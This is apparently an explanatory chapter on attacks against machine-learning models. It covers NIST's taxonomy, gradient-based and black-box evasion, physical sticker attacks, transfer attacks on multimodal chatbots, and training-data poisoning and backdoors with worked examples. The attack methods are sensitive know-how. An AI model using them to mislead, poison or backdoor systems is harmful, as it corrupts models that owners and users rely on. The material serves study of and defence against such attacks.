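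Suppose an attacker contributes photographs to a public collection of road signs. Some show stop signs with a small yellow sticker, and the attacker has labelled these as speed-limit signs. A company trains a classifier on the collection. The classifier reads ordinary signs correctly, but it has learned to associate a yellow sticker with a speed limit. When the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, the classifier reads it as a speed-limit sign.

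The classifier is predictive AI, because it outputs a label. Generative AI produces content such as text or images.

Vassilev and colleagues place this attack, like all poisoning, in the training stage, but it also requires somebody to show the trigger to the camera after deployment. They say backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Generative models are usually trained in two phases, with pre-training on a very large collection of data followed by fine-tuning on a smaller one. Different organisations often carry out the two phases, which gives an attacker more places to interfere.

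The attacker's goal is an integrity violation, because misreading the stop sign is an error that serves the attacker. Unlike Barreno's category of the same name, this one does not require a hostile class. An availability breakdown would interfere with other people's timely and reliable access to the system, but this classifier still works on signs without a yellow sticker. The attack is not a privacy compromise either, because it leaks no information.

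Attackers of generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used. Vassilev and colleagues do not list the kinds of misuse, because the same techniques tend to work whatever the attacker wants to produce.

"Goal" in these categories doesn't include the attacker's motive. An attack belongs to the same category whether the attacker wants to cause an accident, embarrass the carmaker or publish a paper.

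For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- Training data control is the ability to insert or modify some of the training examples.
- Model control is the ability to change the model's parameters.
- Testing data control is the ability to alter inputs to the deployed model.
- Label limit means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples.
- Source code control is the ability to change the learning algorithm or the software libraries it uses.
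- Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see the model's outputs.

The road-sign attacker needs training data control for the photographs and testing data control for the real sign. The label limit does not apply, because the attacker also chose the false labels. Unlike the other items in the list, label limit is a restriction on the attacker rather than a capability. If the managers of the collection labelled every photograph themselves, the limit would apply and the attacker would need a "clean-label" backdoor, which works with correct labels but usually takes more poisoned examples.

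The list for generative AI has only four capabilities. It keeps training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will read while it works.

Attacks can be grouped into three categories by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may only be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Dalvi's spammer, who knew the filter's weights, was close to white-box, and Lowd and Meek's attacker was close to black-box. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box also covers attackers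 who know which defences are in place.

The road-sign attacker could have almost any level of knowledge about the system, and the attack would have the same name. An attacker who knows only that companies train on the collection is near the black-box end, and one who also knows the classifier's architecture has gray-box knowledge.

### Identifiers and main classes

The road-sign attack is backdoor poisoning, identified as NISTAML.023 in the 2025 report. The first two digits after the point normally indicate the attacker's goal, with .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse. The third digit indicates the class of attack. A clean-label version of the same attack would be NISTAML.021.

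The table gives the main classes, with only the digits of each identifier.

| Class | What the attacker does | Stage | Goal | Main capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (.022) | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Deployment | Integrity | Testing data control |
| Black-box evasion (.025) | Does the same using only the model's answers | Deployment | Integrity | Query access |
| Energy-latency attack (.014) | Sends inputs that are costly to process | Deployment | Availability | Query access |
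| Data poisoning (.013) | Corrupts training examples | Training | Availability; for generative AI also integrity | Training data control |
| Targeted poisoning (.024) | Corrupts training so that a few chosen inputs go wrong | Training | Integrity | Training data control |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Teaches the model to respond to a trigger | Training, with the trigger at deployment | Integrity; for generative AI also privacy | Training and testing data control |
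| Model poisoning (.011, .026, .051) | Changes the model itself | Training | Availability or integrity | Model control |
| Membership inference (.033) | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Model extraction (.031) | Works out the model's parameters or architecture | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Prompt injection (.018) | Types instructions that override the developer's | Deployment | All four | Query access |
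| Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Hides instructions in material the system will read | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Resource control |

Vassilev and colleagues discuss attacks on images, text, audio, video and tables, but do not categorise attacks by type of data. An altered photograph and an altered sound recording both count as evasion.

### Where the categories overlap

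Besides the four goals, the index of identifiers has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05), which describes a route into a system rather than a goal. Suppose the road-sign attacker uploads a trained classifier that already contains the backdoor, and a carmaker downloads it. The attack belongs under supply chain because of how it arrived and under integrity because of what it does, so anyone counting incidents by heading has to count it twice or choose one heading.

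Security teams have a practical reason to want the supply chain heading, since vetting suppliers is a separate job from testing models. In the body of the report, Vassilev and colleagues never call supply chain a goal. They also leave ordinary malicious software and other conventional attacks to other taxonomies. The confusion over whether supply chain is a goal comes mostly from the layout of the index.

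The index lists techniques by goal, and many appear under more than one goal because they can serve several. It has 36 entries for attack classes but only 23 different identifiers, and prompt injection has four entries.

The inconsistent numbering is a more practical problem. Model poisoning has separate identifiers under availability, integrity and supply chain. Prompt injection has only one, .018, which looks like an availability identifier even though many attackers use prompt injection to enable misuse. A reader can therefore infer the attacker's goal from NISTAML.026 but not from NISTAML.018. An incident report can give two numbers instead, such as .018 for the technique and .04 for the goal.

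The numbering and index also contain simple mistakes. The index lists "Training data attacks" (.037) under privacy, but the passage with that number is about poisoning. It also omits identifiers .016 and .017, which appear in the text. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, has no number. On the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, NIST has acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins and plans to deal with it in a later revision.

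"Privacy" is the most misleading of the labels, because it covers stealing a company's model (model extraction) as well as exposing a patient's records. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity would call both breaches of confidentiality, and say they followed the usage of researchers in the field. In 2019, Tabassi and colleagues had used a clearer arrangement, treating privacy as the part of confidentiality that concerns personal information. Vassilev and colleagues point out that differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model's outputs can reveal about any one training record, offers no guarantee against model extraction. A buyer who reads that a product "protects against privacy attacks" could easily assume that it protects against model extraction too.

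The division between predictive and generative AI can also be hard to apply, because a generative model can do predictive work. For example, Cisco Talos found that hidden text changed how the language model GPT-4o mini classified phishing emails. This is evasion if the system counts as predictive, but the index has no evasion class for generative systems. The nearest entry there is indirect prompt injection, which fits hidden text that contains instructions but not stray words that merely confuse the model.

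### Comments from the Software Engineering Institute

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made a more basic objection when NIST asked for comments on the 2019 draft. In SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* (January 2020), April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos argued that a system can be secure only relative to a security policy, which sets out what the system has to protect.

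Their example is a camera model that counts people and can save a small picture of each person. One building uses it at a door where staff must show a badge and enter a PIN. The saved pictures help with audits there. If the model misses someone, an intruder can follow an employee inside. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers in a queue. Its policy protects customers' identities, so saving pictures violates it, while missing a customer only makes the staffing figures less accurate.

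Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. This is a security weakness at the door but a robustness issue in the pharmacy. SEI said the pharmacy case would still be a robustness issue even if someone had designed the hat to fool the camera. Under the 2025 scheme, wearing a hat designed to do that is evasion (NISTAML.022) in both places.

SEI was right that an organisation cannot tell from a list of attacks which ones to worry about. But the people who write a policy can leave out something important. The hat is harmless only because this policy does not cover accuracy, and a pharmacy that schedules staff by the camera's count would probably mind if a competitor spoiled the count on purpose. It seems best to use the taxonomy to identify possible attacks and the policy to decide which ones matter.

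SEI's other main requests were to consider whole working systems, look beyond classification, and use the same terms as the rest of cybersecurity. Later NIST work met some of these requests more fully than others.

The five dimensions in the 2025 report do not include security policy. Misuse enablement comes closest to SEI's idea, because what counts as misuse depends on the owner's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues also include a dimension for the attacker's "goals and objectives", a term SEI listed as missing from the draft. SEI meant the attacker's needs in the wider world, such as income or status, whereas the dimension covers only which system property the attacker tries to violate.

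NIST's 2025 report gives more attention to working systems, covering suppliers, the software around a model, and the tools the model can use. It still has no class for one of SEI's examples, an attack on the benchmark data that an organisation uses to check a deployed model. By corrupting that data, an attacker could hide a model's failures or lead its owner to pay for unnecessary retraining. The report's term "testing data control" refers to control of the inputs that a deployed model processes, not of benchmark data.

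SEI objected that the 2019 draft's definitions assumed a model that sorts things into classes. The draft defined poisoning by the number of misclassified examples, which left out attacks on systems that group unlabelled data. Vassilev and colleagues fix this by defining poisoning as any attack during training, but their descriptions of evasion and of backdoors in predictive AI still refer to misclassification.

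The 2025 definition of an availability breakdown uses the phrase "timely and reliable access", as does the US statute that SEI recommended. The treatment of privacy, however, moved away from SEI's advice. SEI had objected even to treating privacy as a type of confidentiality, because it is a human right whose legal meaning varies by country. Five years later, the privacy category also included the theft of trade secrets.

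### Later editions

The previous edition of the NIST report, by Vassilev and colleagues, is dated 2023, although NIST approved it on 2 January 2024. It called the fourth goal for generative AI "abuse", which meant repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, typically by planting text in something the system reads. The 2025 edition's term, "misuse enablement", is not interchangeable with "abuse" because it means defeating the owner's restrictions, and the attacker is often the system's own user. The 2025 edition also introduced the NISTAML identifiers.

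On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on agentic systems, in which a model's outputs become actions, and adds a separate index for attacks on them. NIST also replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", throughout the summary. The only named author is Maia Hamin, who worked on the 2025 edition with Vassilev and colleagues.

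The draft's summary lists the same dimensions as before, so most of the scheme described here will probably carry over. The 2025 report is still the latest final edition. NIST may renumber some attacks before it finalises the draft, so anyone who cites a NISTAML identifier should also give the edition.

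## How can a small change to an input mislead a trained model?

An attacker who wants a trained model to misread an input needs a change that stays within the perturbation budget and raises the model's loss enough to alter its answer. This is the inner part of the robust-training formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the parameters θ fixed:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

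The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single input value, so an attacker who keeps it small can still alter every pixel value at once.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. A single calculation of the gradient gives the direction in which to move each value.

### The first gradient attacks

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors. They first presented the work in 2013, and the online copy is dated 2017. The detectors were support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest margin they can, and neural networks with one hidden layer. They classified files using counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing content can break a PDF, so the simulated attacker could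 only add keywords. Adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get past the linear support vector machine.

The neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. For most malicious files, small changes in any direction hardly affected the networks' score, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that favoured files resembling known legitimate ones. This kept the search from stalling, and many more files evaded detection. Much of the networks' apparent resistance had come from a weakness in the attack, and many people who later tested defences also mistook a weak attack for a strong defence. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), these were the first results to show that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable to evasion.

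Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes a classifier *f* give a chosen wrong label *l*:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, and the last condition keeps all *m* pixel values in the valid range. The problem is similar to Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost, but for images instead of spam. The exact answer is hard to compute for deep networks, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

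"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes attacks on several small networks that read handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For every image tried, the attack found a barely visible change that made the network label the image wrongly. AlexNet labelled one whole set of altered photographs "ostrich".

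Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy on the digits to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly.

### The fast gradient sign method

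Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such small changes can have such a large effect. They started with a linear score, like that of the spam filter. If *w* is the list of weights and the attacker adds a change η (eta) to the input, the new score is

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

The last term is a sum with one product for each input value. Each product is largest when the change has the same sign as the weight and is as large as the limit ε allows, so the change that raises the score most is η = ε sign(*w*). With *n* input values and an average absolute weight of *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*.

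Suppose an image has 150,528 values, the average absolute weight is 0.001, and each value may change by 0.007. Changing one value moves the score by only about 0.000007, but changing all of them so that they push the score in the same direction moves it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.007, or about 1.05. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this could raise the model's confidence in a wrong class from 38 percent to 63 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.003 if all the weights were equally large.

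A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is often close to linear:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes one gradient and moves every pixel value up or down by ε, according to the gradient's sign at that pixel. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer uses the loss for that answer and moves the pixel values in the direction that lowers it.

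Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier. GoogLeNet classified the original picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. They then changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

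Error rates were also high across whole test sets, which are stronger evidence than one picture. With a budget of 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9 percent of altered digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the original pixels are nearly all black or white.

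A larger change does not always mislead the model much more often. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget added only a few points. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss well only near the original image, and one long step goes beyond that region.

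### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit. This is the projection.
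5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.
6. Run the whole search again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and 𝒮 for the allowed changes, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the budget is 8, the step is 2, and the random start puts the pixel at 105. If the gradient is positive for the first two steps, they take the pixel to 107 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Because the other pixels have changed too, the gradient for this one may then turn negative, in which case the next step takes it to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel straight from 100 to 108 and stopped.

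A search like this could get stuck at a poor answer. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this without proving it, and they accepted that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

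### Attacks without access to the model

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which most companies keep secret. An outsider can still send inputs and look at the answers.

If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each pixel value in turn and measuring how the score changes. This would take about 150,000 queries for a 224-by-224 colour image, so attackers look for methods that need fewer. *POBA-GA* (2019) describes a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidate changes, rates each by its size and its effect on the model's confidence, and combines the best ones to make the next generation.

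This takes many more queries when the attacker can't see the scores. When the model returned only a label, the POBA-GA attack had to estimate the confidence by sending 100 noisy copies of each image and counting the labels that came back, which multiplied the number of queries by about 100. An attacker can instead start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the desired one, checking that the answer stays wrong, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with messages.

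In a transfer attack, the attacker can avoid most queries to the target by building a substitute model, computing the change on it, and sending the altered input to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as were used to train the target detectors, and labelled the files with the target's outputs. The attacks worked almost as often as those made with full knowledge of the target.

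Szegedy and colleagues found that changes computed to fool one network can also fool another trained on separate data. Changes computed for one digit-reading network fooled a smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, while changes computed for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6 percent of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore makes evasion harder but does not prevent it.

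### Altered objects

All these attackers edit a digital file. Someone who alters a real object cannot control the distance, angle, light or camera, and any of these could spoil a computed pattern. Some patterns still work, however. OpenAI gives an example in which someone printed an altered picture of a washer on ordinary paper and photographed it with a phone, and the classifier still labelled the washer as a safe.

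In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier of US road signs read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had computed one pattern to work across many photographs of a stop sign taken from different distances and angles, and restricted it to a few patches so that it could pass for graffiti. The classifier read the stop sign as a 45 mph sign in every photograph from the stationary tests and in 84.8 percent of the video frames taken from a moving car.

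These rates are high, but the researchers had trained the classifier themselves and knew its parameters. A real car may also combine many frames, use a map or rely on other sensors. The experiment therefore shows that stickers can mislead a road-sign classifier, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would cause an accident.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can mislead deep networks because the networks behave in fairly linear ways. Engineers design them like this to make them easier to train, but in a linear model with many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. A one-step attack based on a linear approximation succeeds, which is good evidence for this explanation. However, it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people cannot see.

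Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that those patterns are useful. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, and a faint texture may predict "cat" as well as ears do. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

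$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here ρ (rho) and γ (gamma) are positive numbers, Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

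In one experiment, researchers built a training set in which nearly every label would look wrong to a person. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The model can't have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about cats.

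In a companion experiment, researchers built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust model uses. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

This is some of the best evidence for any of the explanations, but it has limits. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples from which a model learns nothing useful, so non-robust features cannot account for every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the features, which the original experiment extracted from models trained on labelled images, are much less useful to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They may therefore be shortcuts that suit one style of training.

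Another possible explanation is that models have seen too little data. In the simplest version, a model learns accidental quirks of its training set and the attacker exploits them. The mislabelled pictures are evidence against this version, since quirks of one training set would not help a model classify new images.

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues made a more careful version of the argument using a simple mathematical model. In this model, a single example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. A training set could therefore be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robust accuracy. This is compatible with the findings of Ilyas and colleagues, because robust features may take more examples to learn.

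#### Superposition

Some recent work looks for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A layer of a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be at right angles to one another. Networks appear to store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If *v*ⱼ is the direction for feature *j* and *a*ⱼ is how active it is, then reading that feature from the layer's activity *h* gives

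$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum, which is interference from other features, is normally small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, and their small effects add up inside the network as they do in the linear score. If 1,000 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, activating each by 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 to the reading for "gibbon".

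In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether networks are vulnerable because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have units. They used toy networks with 100 features and 20 units. Changing the data so that the networks represented more features mostly made them more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced the number of features they represented. Gorton and Lewis found signs of the second effect in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but had to measure superposition indirectly. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they can't establish this because they have no way to vary it in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

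Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In their toy networks, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when there was a dimension for every class. They also suggest that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features similarly. Networks trained on uncorrelated data arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5 percent of the time. Strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, and the rate rose to 98 percent.

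The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the network squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Overlap between classes therefore shapes attacks on networks with few dimensions for their classes, but explains little about attacks on networks with more.

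#### The size of the "cat" region

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, using small colour images with 3,072 values each. Photographs of one class, such as cats, vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently called a cat varied in about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to a person. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, it comes close to almost any picture, including pictures of dogs, so a small change is enough to make the network call a dog a cat.

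Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, as this account predicts, but this is only a correlation. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes from photographs in a dataset, while the machine figure comes from images that a search program built from noise. The dataset also leaves out cartoons, carvings and grainy photocopies, in which people can still recognise cats. The account describes the geometry of the regions but doesn't explain why training produces it, so it could be true alongside any of the other explanations.

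### How vulnerable current models are

An image classifier not trained to resist attacks has almost no defence against an attacker who knows its parameters. One network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified 94.78 percent of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero under a standard set of attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Training on adversarial examples helps considerably, but the researchers judge that even the most robust networks fall far short of human vision.

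Multimodal models, the chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, are harder to attack because their parameters are usually secret. Attackers compute changes on freely available image models and rely on transfer, meaning that the same changes also mislead the chatbot. In a typical test, researchers alter one picture to make the chatbot describe a second picture they have chosen, then score how closely the description matches the second picture.

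By this measure, recent commercial models are still vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported attack success rates of 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7 percent across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. All five models had successors by December 2026.

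These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. The October attack produced an average similarity of only 54.2 percent, so many of its successes must have been loose matches. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results for a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, at which the best attack succeeded 3.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.2, 4.0 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. Letting Claude reason before answering did not lower the rate, which was 15.0 percent. An outsider can often make a chatbot misdescribe a picture, but can much less often make it closely describe a different picture that the outsider has chosen.

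Some evidence suggests that newer generations of models resist attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models against the same attacks. But attacks are also improving. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the October tests, the new method succeeded 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 percent for the best earlier method.

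## How can an attacker corrupt a model through its training?

Poisoning changes a model's parameters, usually by corrupting its training data, whereas evasion leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged. An attacker may need to corrupt a sizeable share of the training data to make the model worse at everything, but can need to corrupt very little to make it wrong about something in particular.

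### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*, studied a learner that requests labelled examples of two kinds, such as spam and legitimate email. On each request there is a probability β (beta) that an adversary supplies the example instead. The adversary can supply anything, and knows the correct rule, how often each message occurs and the current state of the learner's calculation. The learner succeeds if it very probably finds a rule that misclassifies less than a share ε of spam and less than a share ε of legitimate mail. (Here ε is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.)

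The later journal version, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, contains a proof that no learner can guarantee success once

$$\beta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 10 percent, the limit is 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1 percent of the examples.

The proof works by making two different situations look identical. Suppose that either raffle messages are spam and invoices are legitimate (rule A), or the reverse (rule B). The two rules agree about all other mail. Whichever rule is correct, one of these two types makes up 10 percent of real spam and the other makes up 10 percent of legitimate mail. The attacker plants invoices among the spam examples if rule A is correct, and raffle messages if rule B is. With β at 9.1 percent, the learner's spam examples look like this:

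| Type of message | If rule A is correct | If rule B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 9.1% (genuine) | 9.1% (planted) |
| Invoice | 9.1% (planted) | 9.1% (genuine) |
| Other spam | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The attacker does the opposite to the legitimate examples, so their proportions also match under either rule. More data therefore doesn't help the learner tell the rules apart. If it chooses the wrong rule, it misclassifies 10 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail.

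The result holds for any amount of data and computing power, under two conditions. The possible rules must include two that differ in this way, as nearly any useful set of rules does, and the learner must be required to cope with every possible distribution of messages, including the one in the example. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can guarantee, but a particular filter may do better on particular mail. Kearns and Li also proved that, for a finite set of rules and with enough examples, a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible is good enough if β is below ε/4, or 2.5 percent here. Finding that rule may take impractically long.

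Random errors are much easier to tolerate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many learning algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, as long as the error rate stays clearly below one half.

Vassilev and colleagues list Kearns and Li's work among the early instances of evasion. This appears to be a mistake, because the adversary in the theorem corrupts the training examples and does not alter inputs to the finished model. The work belongs under poisoning, although its adversary is hypothetical. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack came in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

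The 9.1 percent limit also has little bearing on attackers with narrow aims. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work considered attackers who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want mistakes on particular inputs. For example, a spammer who wants one advertisement delivered doesn't need the filter to fail on a tenth of all mail.

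### Making a model worse at everything

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy so far that people stop using it. Suppose a naive Bayes filter trains on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, and "meeting" appears in 50 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word's weight is ln(0.05/0.10), or −0.7. An attacker sends 100 more spam messages containing "meeting", and the provider correctly labels them as spam and adds them to the training data. The word now appears in 150 of 1,100 spam messages, so its weight rises to ln(0.136/0.10), or +0.3. If the messages also contain hundreds of other everyday words, the filter will start blocking ordinary mail. Blaine Nelson and colleagues built an attack like this in 2008.

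In 2012, Battista Biggio and colleagues calculated which examples would do the most harm to a support vector machine. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\theta^*,D_{\text{val}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta,D_{\text{train}}\cup D_p)$$

Here *D*ₚ is the set of poisoned examples, *D*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is the clean training data, and *D*ᵥₐₗ is separate data on which the attacker measures the damage. The second part is ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ*. The attacker looks for poisoned examples that make the trained model perform as badly as possible. This is harder than evasion because every change to the poison also changes the parameters, which stay fixed during an evasion search.

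The calculation may also require access to the model and its training data. An attacker without either can instead mislabel examples, but may have to corrupt a large percentage of the data. Availability poisoning is usually the easiest kind to notice, because a developer who tests the model will see its accuracy fall.

### Causing one chosen mistake

Targeted poisoning avoids this problem by changing the model's answer on only a few inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily. For example, to make a classifier misread one photograph of a stop sign, the attacker adds several copies of the photograph to the training data, labelled "speed limit".

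In a clean-label attack, someone other than the attacker labels the training data. Ali Shafahi and colleagues developed one method, called feature collision. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a speed-limit sign until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a stop-sign photograph that the attacker wants misclassified. People still see a speed-limit sign and label it correctly. A classifier trained on the altered picture learns to associate that representation with the label "speed limit", so it tends to give the stop-sign photograph the same label.

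Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested a targeted attack on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They wanted a model trained on the collection to give a chosen image a particular wrong label. Their simulated attacker could replace images but not edit captions, so they selected 1,000 images whose captions already mentioned that label and replaced them in a private copy of the collection. This was 0.00025 percent of the data, yet a model trained on it gave the chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, they replaced 1,000 images to try to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a chosen picture as unsuitable for work, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

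The attacker in these tests had an easier job than Shafahi's, because nobody checks by hand whether 400 million images match their captions.

### Planting a trigger

A targeted attack works only on inputs chosen before training, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker cause a mistake on any input later by adding the trigger to it. Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as BadNets. Their trigger was a small patch on an image, like the yellow sticker on the stop sign.

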